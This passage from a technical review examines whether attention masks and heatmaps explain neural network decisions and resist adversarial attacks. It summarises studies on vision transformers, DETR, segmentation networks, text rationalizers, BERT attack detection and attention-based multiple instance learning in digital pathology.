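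A linear model shows why this conclusion is too strong. Suppose an X-ray has 1,000 entries, each giving brightness relative to the average grey, and the model gives every entry a weight of 0.05. A nodule fills 100 entries with the value 1, and the other 900 are 0. The score is 5, all of it from the nodule, so a heatmap of the contributions correctly marks only the nodule. But the smallest perturbation that brings the score to 0, measured by Euclidean length, lowers every entry by 0.1. Nine tenths of the changed entries lie outside the nodule, so the heatmap fails the test even though it is faithful to the model.

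The heatmap shows how much each entry added to the score, while the perturbation depends on how much each could add if it changed. A heatmap of the gradient would pass the test in this example because it would mark all 1,000 entries equally, but it would not show a doctor that the nodule had produced the score.

The test is more useful for checking what a mask excludes. If a small change in a dark area can alter the prediction, that area is not irrelevant. This can happen in a network with learned gates, where a dark area can still affect the output by changing the mask the network computes. If the mask is supplied in advance, changes to the background cannot reach the classifier, so the mask always passes the test, and passing does not help explain why the network chose its class.

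Woods and colleagues' alternative is to use the attacks themselves as explanations. In ordinary networks, the perturbations look like noise, so they first train a network to have smaller slopes. They add this penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{penalty} = \psi \cdot \underset{i,\,j}{\text{mean}} \left(\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

The mean is taken over every input entry $x_j$ and a random selection of the outputs $y_i$, redrawn for each calculation, and $\psi$ sets the strength of the penalty. A mask is meant to limit an attack by reducing how many entries affect the output, whereas this penalty reduces how much each entry affects it. Some networks are trained with both the penalty and adversarial training.

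To explain a prediction, they then alter the image by a fixed amount to raise or lower the score of a chosen class, and compare the result with the original. One network mistook a sandwich for a doughnut. Raising the doughnut score produced a hole where the bun had a wrinkle, and raising the sandwich score made the filling more visible. In an X-ray, they could remove or emphasize the nodule. Unlike a heatmap, these images suggest which property of a region matters.

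The method's changes to an image do not necessarily show what led to the network's original decision. When the researchers raised the score for "horse" in the sandwich image, the method added legs and turned part of the picture into a saddle. This shows what the network associates with horses, but the network had not predicted a horse. The method also requires replacing the network with a more robust and usually less accurate one. On CIFAR-10, one of their robust networks was 68.4% accurate on clean images, compared with 92.2% for an ordinary network of the same design.

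Robust training did not fully resolve the mismatch with Grad-CAM either. In the X-ray example, an early version of it concentrated the perturbation, which suggests that the network's fragility partly caused the first result. But even in a robust ImageNet network, the perturbations often missed the regions that Grad-CAM marked.

### CBAM against a plain network

Few studies compare the same architecture with and without learned gates. *Impact of Attention on Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Agrawal, Sonbhadra and colleagues, 2021) compares ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, with and without CBAM, the module that gates channels and then locations. The study used no adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The PGD attack had a budget of 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255,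 and took steps of 0.01.

| Images and network | Clean | FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 83.03% | 13.57% | 0.02% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, CBAM | 80.40% | 0.37% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 77.20% | 13.40% | 0.17% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, CBAM | 75.69% | 19.29% | 12.60% | 2.84% |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain | 89.89% | 42.42% | 4.32% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, CBAM | 92.73% | 17.59% | 0% | 0% |

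CBAM made the network easier to fool on the two image sets with ten classes and harder to fool on CIFAR-100. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that whether CBAM helps may depend on the number of classes. Three image sets are too few to establish this, especially as they also differ in other ways. PGD had a clearer effect, reducing almost every network's accuracy to zero.

The comparison also shows that FGSM is a weak attack. Five steps of 0.01 can change a pixel by at most 0.05, the same limit as the FGSM attack in the table. On CIFAR-10, those steps reduced the plain network's accuracy to almost nothing, while FGSM left it at 13.57%. With CBAM, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.37% to 6.85% as the FGSM budget grew from 0.05 to 0.3. A larger budget includes every smaller perturbation, so an effective attack could not become less successful as its budget grew. FGSM was probably overshooting the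 harmful changes.

Even the favourable result on CIFAR-100 may partly reflect a weak attack. The researchers also ran transfer attacks, which compute a perturbation on one network and apply it to another. Five steps of PGD computed on the plain network caused an error of 84.64% in the CBAM network, nearly as high as the 87.40% from attacking CBAM directly. An attacker with full access to a network should normally do much better than a transfer attack, so the small difference could mean that CBAM's gradients were a poor guide, as in gradient masking. When the perturbations came from a third network, a VGG-16, the plain and CBAM networks had almost identical errors of 71.74% and 71.54%.

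CBAM's skip connections also carry features around both gates, so the results provide little evidence about a network that must classify from masked features alone. Kimura and Tanaka (2019), in *Intentional Attention Mask Transformation for Robust CNN Classification*, found that sharpening a learned mask helped on noisy photographs of faces, but they added random noise, which doesn't test resistance to an adversarial attack.

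### Repeated looks and adversarial training

Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, obtained the strongest results for a learned mask by combining it with adversarial training. Their network processes the image once with a modified ResNet-152 to get keys and values at 784 locations. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, then produces four queries. Each query gives a softmax mask, which the network uses to average the values, and the four averages go back into the LSTM. The cycle repeats 2 to 16 times before the LSTM's final output determines the class. The class depends on the image only through these averages.

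The researchers trained on attacked ImageNet images and tested with an attack budget of 16/255. The attacker always tried to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives accuracy on clean images and after 1,000 steps of PGD.

| Network | PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10 | 70.66% | 29.50% |
| 2 rounds of attention | 10 | 72.30% | 33.97% |
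| 4 rounds | 10 | 72.48% | 37.99% |
| 16 rounds | 10 | 72.54% | 38.70% |
| ResNet-152 | 30 | 63.62% | 36.18% |
| 16 rounds | 30 | 64.55% | 46.11% |

With 16 rounds of attention, the network gained 9.2 points over ResNet-152 under the weaker training and 9.9 under the stronger one. Stronger training alone gave ResNet-152 6.7 points but lowered its clean accuracy by 7 points, while attention did not lower clean accuracy. The two improvements therefore seem largely separate. Zoran and colleagues did not test an attention network without adversarial training, so it is unknown how much protection its masks would give alone.

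The advantage was smaller when the attacker only had to cause any error rather than a particular one. After 200 steps of this easier attack, accuracy was 9.8% with attention and 6.3% without. With a budget of 4/255, the figures were 46.75% and 39.7%. An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs did less damage than PGD, which suggests that masked gradients did not cause the high scores. The researchers acknowledge, however, that PGD may not be the best attack on a network that processes an image repeatedly.

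The networks differed in more than attention. Zoran and colleagues also changed the ResNet to produce a 28-by-28 grid instead of a 7-by-7 one, and added the LSTM and other layers. A version with the same grid and LSTM but uniform attention weights would show what the masks contribute. The comparison between two and four rounds is better evidence, because the extra rounds add computation without adding parameters. But it doesn't separate the effect of attending to the image again from the effect of further processing by the LSTM.

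Zoran and colleagues also explain the benefit differently from Jetley and colleagues. They suggest that a local perturbation has less effect because the masks draw on large parts of the image and change between rounds, not because they narrow the area that counts. Many successful perturbations did contain large, recognizable shapes, such as a beaver's head added to a picture of a wallet. In other cases, the attack drew some masks away from the main object.

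*QUEST* (2026) gives a similar account of image transformers. Its modified attention spreads more evenly over the relevant object, whereas standard attention concentrates on a few parts. A small transformer with the modified attention was more robust than the standard version under FGSM, PGD and two further attacks. In the linear example with 16 squares, if the attacker has a limit $r$ on the total length of the perturbation instead of a limit per pixel, the largest shift is

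$$\Delta s = r \, \|w\|_2 \sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

The square root is 0.25 when all squares have equal weight and 0.71 when two squares split all the weight equally, so the narrower mask makes the score 2.8 times as sensitive to this kind of attack. A narrow mask can still be worthwhile if the squares it leaves out contain no evidence, but a mask that concentrates on part of an object would usually be a disadvantage.

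### Removing text that an attacker adds

Masking has a better chance of helping with text, because an attacker often adds words instead of altering existing ones. Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932, and someone appends a sentence about a stadium that opened in 1987. A system asked when the bridge opened may answer 1987. A selector that removes the added sentence prevents this error, because the predictor never receives that sentence.

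*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) reports tests of selector-predictor models under such attacks. The models showed some promise and did much better when the selector removed the added text. But the results varied considerably with the words the researchers added and where they put them, so a model that resists a sentence at the end of a passage could fail when the same sentence comes at the beginning.

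Training the selector to match passages that people had marked as relevant did not guarantee greater robustness. A selector that has learned to find relevant sentences in clean text may still accept an attack sentence written to resemble one. Additional training to exclude attack text improved performance by up to 4.9%, and masks for photographs also worked better when training had prepared them for the attack. More robust predictions do not imply more stable selections, though. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024), adversarial training of the predictions did not make the selected words significantly more stable.

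### Evaluations with stronger attacks

The standard test for image classifiers has become stricter since most of these experiments. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that many defences appeared robust only because they masked gradients, and later failed against better attacks. Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence. Three of them use gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs and so can still work when the gradients are misleading.

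*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models not designed for robustness to below 10% accuracy. In two comparisons of training set-ups, a milder test with FGSM and PGD showed an improvement that AutoAttack did not, although the differences were not statistically significant. The study used the milder test because AutoAttack left too little accuracy to compare, and it cites criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations can alter images noticeably. But the few points that separated the masked and plain networks in the bird test would be of little practical use as a defence if AutoAttack reduced both to almost nothing.

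*QUEST* includes AutoAttack in its tests and still finds an advantage over standard attention, so changing how attention spreads can have some effect under a strong attack. The comparison uses networks trained with a standard recipe, and an advantage of one over the other does not make either secure.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents A3, a method related to masking that strengthens some internal features and weakens others. A3 improved robustness across several models, image sets and training methods, in tests that included AutoAttack, but modestly reduced accuracy on clean images. Rescaling features can therefore contribute to a defence. But A3 selects features, not regions of the image, so its success doesn't support the idea that hiding the background helps.

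Knowing which regions of an image are important may help more during training than for blocking attacks afterwards. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes adversarial training that leaves the salient parts of the training images unperturbed, so that the network can still learn from their details. The researchers tested the networks with AutoAttack at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, allowing it to change any pixel, including those in the salient regions. The training improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

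## What happens to the mask under attack

A fooling rate records only whether the output changed. Someone who reads the heatmap also needs to know what the attack did to the mask. Suppose a network labels road signs, and its mask for a clean photograph of a stop sign is brightest on the sign. An attack can then mislead a reader in different ways:

- The label changes to "speed limit" and the mask stays on the sign. The heatmap gives no warning and makes the wrong label look well founded.
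- The label changes and the mask moves, perhaps to a sticker on a nearby wall. The heatmap can alert a reader, provided someone looks at it.
- The mask moves to the wall and the label is still "stop". The reader may reject a correct prediction. A similar change could also make a biased model's mask look harmless.

### A wrong label with an unchanged mask

Vaishnavi and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which they supplied the object masks in advance and the attacker could not move them. An ordinarily trained network still misclassified nearly every attacked COCO image. A heatmap of those masks would have shown the correct object beside nearly every wrong label.

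Nguyen, Georgiev and colleagues (2017), in *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises*, tried to use a stable mask to detect attacks. Their masks came from a latent attention network, a separate network that learns which pixels of an image raise a classifier's loss most when replaced with noise. The classifier does not use the mask to make its prediction, so the mask is a post-hoc explanation.

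The detector combines three networks. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, labels the image, and the latent attention network computes a mask from the same image. A mask classifier then predicts the label from the mask alone, which is possible because images of the same class tend to have similar masks. If the two labels differ, the detector reports an attack.

On CIFAR-10, the mask classifier gave the same label before and after the attack for 86.3% of images under FGSM, 87.8% under JSMA (which changes a few influential pixels), and 99.7% under C&W. The detector caught between 86% and 96% of the successful attacks, depending on the method.

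These detection rates are less impressive than they look, because a mask classifier that guessed at random among CIFAR-10's ten classes would disagree with AlexNet about 90% of the time and so flag about 90% of attacks. The detector also flagged 38.6% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, it would raise about 386 false alarms for every attack.

Most of the detector's errors came from the masks. The mask classifier was right for only 60% of clean images, compared with 82% for AlexNet. When Nguyen and colleagues kept only the images whose clean masks led to the correct label, the detector made no mistakes. But nobody could apply this filter in practice, because it requires the true label and a clean copy of the image.

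The masks probably stayed stable because the attacks targeted a different network. A perturbation computed from AlexNet's gradients may have little effect on a latent attention network, which has different weights. This stability is useful for detecting attacks but makes the mask a worse explanation. The mask is supposed to show what AlexNet relied on, but on an attacked image it still marks the pixels that support the old label and so does not explain the new one.

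Nguyen and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector, although they acknowledge that such attackers often get around defences. This attacker would have to change the image's label and the mask's label together. All three networks have usable gradients, and nothing in the design makes the latent attention network hard to fool. The detector would therefore probably fail, though a test is needed to show how much larger the perturbation would have to be.

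### How one patch can attract every query

When a network computes its own mask, an attacker can try to change it. Vision transformers are a natural target because they cut an image into squares and treat each square as a token with a mask over all the others. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) compares the effects of filling some of the squares with random damage or an adversarial patch. The transformers gave little attention to the random damage and coped with it better than convolutional networks did. However, adversarial patches drew their attention, and the transformers were more vulnerable to these patches than convolutional networks were.

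Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, trace this weakness to the dot product. Each query $q_j$ scores a patch by taking the dot product with the patch's key $k$. If the queries have a common part $c$, so that $q_j = c + r_j$, the score is

$$k \cdot q_j = k \cdot c + k \cdot r_j$$

Moving the key in the direction of $c$ raises the first term for every query, which raises the score of one location in all the masks. The softmax does not remove this increase because the other locations in each mask do not share it. In the additive formula of Jetley and colleagues, a shared term cancelled out because it was the same for all locations in one mask.

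The softmax then magnifies the advantage. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. If all the squares have equal scores, each gets about 0.5% of the weight. Raising one square's score by 5 gives it 43% of the weight, and raising it by 10 gives it 99%, so nearly all of the head's output can come from 0.5% of the image.

The attack is easier when the queries lie close together and far from the keys, because a single direction then works for all of them. It is also easier when the query and key matrices are large, since they amplify small changes in the input, and when the vectors have many entries. Trained networks tend to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the query and key matrices together could amplify a change by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 for random weights before training.

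### Why standard attacks underestimated the weakness

A small change to the input can affect a head's output through the value vectors or through the mask. Lovisotto and colleagues measured both effects on a natural image and found that the effect through the mask was typically about a twentieth as large. This happens because the gradient of a softmax is close to 0 when one weight is close to 1. PGD follows the gradient, so it mostly changes the values and barely changes the mask, even though a larger change to the input could move the mask a long way.

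They therefore gave the attacker a second goal of raising the patch's compatibility scores before the softmax. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images with a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner. Networks with names ending in 384 take larger images, so the patch covers only 0.17% of the area. DeiT networks have much the same design as ViT networks but are trained differently.

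| Network | Clean accuracy | Standard patch attack | Attack that also targets the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (no attention) | 80.6% | 49.0% | none |
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

A patch covering half a percent of the image reduced accuracy to zero only in the two smallest vision transformers, where the standard attack had already caused nearly all of the drop. Targeting the mask made the clearest difference in ViT-B-384. DeiT-B-384 still classified about 40% of the images correctly. The ResNet did better than every transformer in the table, though a patch in the centre of the image might have harmed it more.

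The evidence that the mask itself was responsible is stronger for DETR, an object detector that passes a convolutional network's features to a transformer. Its usual score, mean average precision, measures how well the predicted boxes and labels match the true ones. One version scored 54.41 on clean images and 31.76 after a standard attack with a 64-by-64-pixel patch, which covered less than 0.64% of the image. When the attack also targeted the mask, the score fell to 2.07. Lovisotto and colleagues then optimized the patch only to draw attention to itself in the transformer's first layer, without trying to change the output, and the score was 2.05. They had excluded boxes that mostly overlapped the patch, so the detector was missing objects elsewhere in the image.

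Other versions of DETR were more robust, scoring 4.19, 7.34 and 21.03 with the same patch and the combined attack. The paper's abstract mentions scores below 3 together with patches covering 0.5% of the image, but the lowest score with a patch that size was 3.30.

### What a reader would see

In the DETR attack, the detector missed the other objects because its attention had gone to the patch. A heatmap of the targeted layer would show this accurately, with a bright spot on the patch. This faithfulness is useful, since a reader who sees every query drawn to one corner has good reason to distrust the result. But a car or a security camera uses its detector's output without anyone looking at a heatmap. A single bright spot is also ambiguous, because image transformers have attention sinks that can fall on irrelevant areas of clean images.

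Similarly, a selector can keep a sentence that the attacker has added. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* therefore reports how often the selected text includes the attack, as well as the accuracy. Under the strongest attack, many selector-predictor models lost less than 10% of their performance, while models that read the full text lost 11% to 27%. Models whose selectors were trained on passages that people had marked in clean text lost 4 to 10 points more than those without such training, so the training evidently did not make the selectors leave out deceptive text.

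### Global attention in segmentation

Moving the mask is especially damaging in segmentation, where a network must label every pixel and one patch may affect all of them. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with different amounts of attention. The attacker placed a 150-by-150-pixel patch in a corner of the image and tried to replace every label with a chosen wrong one. The attack's score was the average Jaccard overlap between the network's labels and the attacker's, so a lower score means a more robust network.

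A convolutional network without attention scored 5.86%, a transformer with attention limited to a local window scored 29.25%, and one with global attention scored 74.57%. These networks differ in many other ways, but two more results suggest that attention contributes to the differences in score. A convolutional network with a global attention module scored 40.42%, while a transformer-like network that averages neighbouring features instead of using attention scored only 9.57%.

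The advantage of local attention may not extend to other attacks. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that local attention made classifiers less robust than global attention when the attacker could change every pixel slightly. They suggest that global attention lets a classifier use undamaged evidence elsewhere in the image, but in segmentation it spreads the damage from a patch.

### Attention that follows pointers

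Some image transformers do not compare queries with keys. In deformable attention, each query predicts a few positions to look at, often four, and a weight for each. For one head, the output at query $q$ is

$$o_q = \sum_{k=1}^{R} A_{qk} \, W x(p_q + \Delta p_{qk})$$

Here $p_q$ is a reference position, the offsets $\Delta p_{qk}$ are pointers to the $R$ chosen positions, and $x(\cdot)$ is the feature found there. The network computes the pointers and the weights from the query's own features. Designers adopted this scheme to save computation, but it also removes the weakness that Lovisotto and colleagues described. A patch cannot draw a query's attention by changing its key, because the network does not compare queries with keys. If none of a query's pointers points to the patch, the patch contributes nothing to that query's output in this layer.

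*Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that an attack designed for dot-product attention did little harm to a deformable version of DETR, even with larger patches. Its attacks on the pointers reduced the model's average precision to 0% with patches covering less than 1% of the image. In one version, a patch redirects the pointers to a second patch, which contains the pattern that fools the detector.

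The first patch can do this because convolutional layers and earlier attention layers have already mixed information from other positions, presumably including the patch, into the features at a query. Networks with more attention layers were harder to attack.

Alam and colleagues got a similar result with a system that combines seven camera views to locate pedestrians. Patches covering about 0.1% of the total view reduced its detection accuracy to 0%. The attack could succeed even when the two kinds of patch were in different cameras' views. The researchers built the patches from 360 frames of each image collection and tested them on only 40, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a fall to 0% is strong evidence of the weakness.

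The pair of patches also makes the heatmap harder to interpret. A map of the pointers would be bright on the second patch, but the first patch, which redirected the pointers, could remain dark. Similarly, the ruler beside the skin lesion changed the mask without being highlighted by it. Someone who removed only the highlighted patch would leave the first one in place.

### A changed explanation for the same label

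An attacker may want to change the explanation without changing the output. The best-known evidence concerns post-hoc heatmaps. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows that two nearly identical images can get the same label but very different heatmaps. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reproduces examples for three methods based on gradients or on differences from a reference image. In each example, the perturbed image kept its label, but the heatmap moved to features that a person would not consider important.

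A function of two inputs shows how this can happen. Let the score be the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$. At the point (1.01, 1.00), the score is 1.01, and its gradient is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. At (1.00, 1.01), the score is still 1.01, but the gradient is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second. Changing each input by 0.01 has moved a gradient heatmap entirely from the first input to the second.

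An image has so many pixel values that an attacker can usually find a direction of change that alters the explanation but barely affects the score. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* reports that the direction that changes the heatmap fastest can be at right angles to the one that changes the prediction fastest. A network whose predictions are robust may therefore still have explanations that an attacker can change.

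Explanations can also change without an attacker. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added random noise to handwritten digits. The network's class probabilities barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, sometimes dramatically for LIME.

An unstable heatmap can still be faithful. In the example with two inputs, the gradient was correct at both points, and the instability came from the function. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* likewise warns against concluding from its results that the heatmap methods are broken. The results do show that a heatmap for one image is a poor guide to how the network treats images that look the same.

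### Does the same happen to learned masks?

Learned masks should be vulnerable to attack when several locations carry the same evidence, because the weight can then move between them without changing the output. Jain and Wallace found many masks that left the output almost unchanged, but they changed the weights directly, so their results do not show that an attacker could produce those masks by changing the input.

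There is less evidence about how learned masks respond to changed inputs than about how post-hoc heatmaps do. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that slight perturbations of an image can change a vision transformer's attention map, and cites a similar result for small changes to word vectors. It proposes that a faithful transformer should keep both its attention map and its predictions stable under such perturbations, because stability in one does not guarantee stability in the other. This makes sense as a safety requirement, but a stable mask is not necessarily faithful, since a mask that was the same for every input would be perfectly stable without explaining anything.

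The closest equivalent is an attack on selectors. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* searches for short sequences of words that an attacker can insert into any text in a dataset to change which words the model selects without changing its prediction. The attacker needs full access to the trained model. Inserted words are also easier to notice than slightly altered pixels, so a careful reader might spot the tampering.

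The synonym test by Zheng and colleagues suggests that selectors can be unstable even without an attack, so someone auditing such a model could draw different conclusions from two reviews that mean the same thing.

### Training with perturbed attention scores

One response is to prepare the network for changes in its mask. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, applied adversarial training to the attention scores of the recurrent networks that Jain and Wallace had studied. At each step, they shifted the scores $c$ in the direction that raised the loss most, before the softmax:

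$$c' = c + \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2} \qquad\qquad g = \nabla_c L$$

The network then learned to predict correctly from both the original and the shifted scores. A second version set the direction of the shift using the differences between the words' scores.

The table gives the correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based measure of each word's importance. Kitada and Iyatomi used Pearson's correlation because rankings of unimportant words are noisy. Their values are therefore not comparable with Jain and Wallace's, which are rank correlations.

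| Task | Ordinary training | Random shifts | Adversarial shifts | Adversarial shifts based on score differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.652 | 0.531 | 0.852 | 0.876 |
| IMDB | 0.788 | 0.628 | 0.819 | 0.861 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.897 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.765 | 0.614 | 0.771 | 0.784 |
| SNLI | 0.764 | 0.569 | 0.792 | 0.818 |

The correlation rose substantially for short review sentences and only slightly for the CNN questions. Predictions also improved. On SST, the second version raised the F1 score from 79.27% to 82.20%, but random shifts raised it to 81.90%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from adding noise of any kind to the scores, while the higher correlation depends on choosing harmful shifts.

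The earlier formula suggests a reason. The effect of a compatibility score is $a_k(v_k - s)$, where $a_k$ is the attention weight, $v_k$ is what the word would add at full weight, and $s$ is the class score. Training the network to withstand shifts in the scores should push this product towards zero. The network can do this by putting nearly all the weight on one word, since $s$ is then almost equal to that word's $v_k$. The first version did tend to concentrate attention on a few words. But the network could also make all the words' vectors similar, and then any change to the mask would have little effect on the output.

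Kitada and Iyatomi report no results on attacked texts. Their training changes the attention scores but not the word vectors, whereas an attack on the input would usually change both. The method may make masks agree better with gradients, but it is unknown whether the masks would stay the same under attack.

*Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) applies a related method to transformers. During training, an added component blocks the attention links whose removal changes the prediction most, with a penalty for each link it blocks. In the phrase "a smile on your face", it stopped "on" from attending to "smile", the word that reveals the sentiment. BERT's average score over seven tasks rose from 76.4 to 77.6, while training for longer without the method raised it only to 76.5. Blocking the obvious keyword forces the network to use other words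 too. That may help against an attacker who changes the keyword, but it could also make the mask less clear-cut.

### Limits on the largest weights

If the danger is that one patch takes nearly all the attention, a network can limit how much any location may receive. Yuan and colleagues did this by squeezing each compatibility score $c$ into a fixed range before the softmax:

$$c' = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{1+|c|} + 1\right) \ln\!\left((N-1)\,\frac{T}{1-T}\right)$$

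Here $N$ is the number of locations and $T$ is the largest weight allowed. The fraction $c/(1+|c|)$ lies between −1 and 1, so $c'$ lies between 0 and the logarithm. A location's weight is largest when it has the highest possible $c'$ and all the others have 0, and that weight is exactly $T$.

They chose $T = 0.3$, but the formula usually has a much stronger effect than you would expect from that value. In the example with 196 squares, one square scored 10 and all the others scored 0. That square got 99% of the weight without the limit and gets about 3.7% with it. The limit also takes weight away from squares that deserve attention, so the network has to learn to work with flatter masks.

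For SegFormer, a segmentation transformer, the limit reduced the overlap with the attacker's labels from 49.32% to 34.11%, while the overlap with the correct labels on clean images fell only from 48.25% to 48.10%. Yuan and colleagues also tried randomly dropping half the attention weights, both in training and in use. This alone lowered the overlap with the attacker's labels to 46.77%. Both measures together lowered it to 33.72%, so most of the reduction came from the limit.

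The two measures protect the mask only partially. They reduced the attacker's overlap to 51.70% in the network with global attention that had scored about 79% under attack. Larger patches also remained more effective. For SegFormer with both measures, the attacker's overlap was 13.65% with a patch 100 pixels wide and 42.74% with one 175 pixels wide.

An attack could still work through the values, because a patch with a very long value vector could dominate the sum even at a limited weight. The networks that Pruthi and colleagues trained to mislead readers used the same workaround. Limiting the mask might also hide signs of an attack, because the mask could no longer show the patch receiving nearly all the attention.

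The method could be harder to use in language models, whose heads often put most of their weight on an attention sink when their output isn't needed. A limit of 0.3 would force such a head to spread the excess weight over ordinary words, unless the model could switch the head off another way, such as with an output gate.

### Detecting attacks from gates on attention heads

An attack may also change which parts of a network are needed for its output. Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022) looked for such changes in BERT in *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*. For each text, they froze the model's weights and placed a gate on each of its 144 attention heads. They then adjusted the gates to favour the heads that best supported the model's predicted class and closed the rest. Usually 20 to 40 gates stayed open. BERT does not use these gates to make its prediction, so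 the resulting mask is a post-hoc explanation.

A separate classifier used the gate values to decide whether someone had tampered with the text. Its other inputs were whether the prediction stayed the same when the researchers swapped the open and closed heads in the middle layers, and whether classifiers attached to successive layers agreed with the final prediction. More than two of these layer classifiers disagreed with the final prediction for 52.5% of the adversarial texts, compared with 23.1% of the authentic ones.

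Across ten language tasks and 11 kinds of attack, the full detector classified 72.6% to 91.8% of the texts correctly, depending on the task. With the gate values alone, the range was 66.4% to 83.1%. On average, the detector was about 7.5 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method for each task.

When Biju and colleagues plotted the gates in two dimensions, those for an adversarial text fell among the gates for authentic texts of the wrong class that BERT had predicted. The latent attention masks of Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, had mostly kept the class of the original image. The results differ because a separate network computed the masks from pixels that had barely changed, while Biju and colleagues fitted the gates to reproduce BERT's wrong answer. Reading the gates would therefore show how BERT arrived at that answer, but would give only a weak hint that an attack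 had caused it.

The detector also worked on attack types missing from its training. When it trained on three quarters of the types, its accuracy on the others was 67.0% to 83.6%, about the same as its accuracy on all the types together. When it trained on only a quarter, its accuracy on the others fell to between 57.4% and 66.8%, but its accuracy on all the types together was about as low. Biju and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to having fewer training examples rather than to the unfamiliar attacks. The test attacks were all designed to fool only BERT, so an attacker who also tried to make the gates look normal could be considerably harder to detect.

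## Attention maps in digital pathology

Pathologists diagnose cancer largely by examining thin, stained slices of tissue on slides. Many laboratories now scan their slides, and neural networks can classify the scans. Developers often display a network's attention as a heatmap over the scan. Pathologists can compare the heatmap with the tissue, but they still need to know what a bright area means.

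### One label for thousands of tiles

A scanned slide can have billions of pixels, too many for an ordinary image classifier. Software therefore cuts the slide into thousands of tiles, often 256 by 256 pixels each, and a pretrained network turns each tile into a feature vector. Labelling the tiles would take experts too long, so each training slide usually has one label, such as "tumour" or "normal".

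This kind of training is multiple instance learning (MIL). The slide is a "bag" and its tiles are "instances". In the standard version, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, but the network never receives the instance labels.

The network has to pool the tile vectors into one vector for the slide. A plain average dilutes small tumours. If 10 of 10,000 tiles contain tumour, they supply only a thousandth of the average. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a weighted average whose weights the network learns to compute:

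$$z = \sum_{k} a_k h_k \qquad\qquad a_k = \frac{\exp\{w^\top(\tanh(V h_k) \odot \sigma(U h_k))\}}{\sum_{j} \exp\{w^\top(\tanh(V h_j) \odot \sigma(U h_j))\}}$$

Here $h_k$ is the vector of tile $k$, and the network learns $V$, $U$ and $w$. The tanh factor turns the tile's features into a list of numbers between −1 and 1, which can raise or lower the tile's score. The sigmoid factor scales each number by a gate between 0 and 1. The vector $w$ then combines the gated numbers into one score, and the softmax turns the scores of all the tiles into attention weights.

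In an invented example, the tanh factor gives 0.9 and −0.8 for a tile, and $w$ is (3, 2). The score would be 1.1 without gates, but gates of 0.95 and 0.1 raise it to 2.4 by shrinking the second number almost to zero. Ilse and colleagues added the gates because tanh is almost linear for inputs between −1 and 1, which limits the relations the network can learn.

This design avoids one problem with the masks on text and photographs. Each vector comes from a single tile, so a bright tile in the heatmap refers to the tissue in that tile.

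### Reading tile weights as evidence

Ilse and colleagues hoped that the highest attention weights in a positive bag would fall on the positive instances, and they used the weights in place of the missing tile labels. They wanted doctors to receive the important regions along with the diagnosis.

How much a network needs its attention mask depends on the task. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, compared attention with a plain average by the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph node slides used to test detection of spreading breast cancer, the average reached 62.5% and attention 98.7%. The mask made little difference in lung cancer. For telling two subtypes apart, the average reached 96.9% and attention 97.6%. For predicting a mutation in the gene TP53, the average reached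 74.5% and attention 74.0%. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with uniform weights therefore gives little reason to read a heatmap from the mutation task as an explanation.

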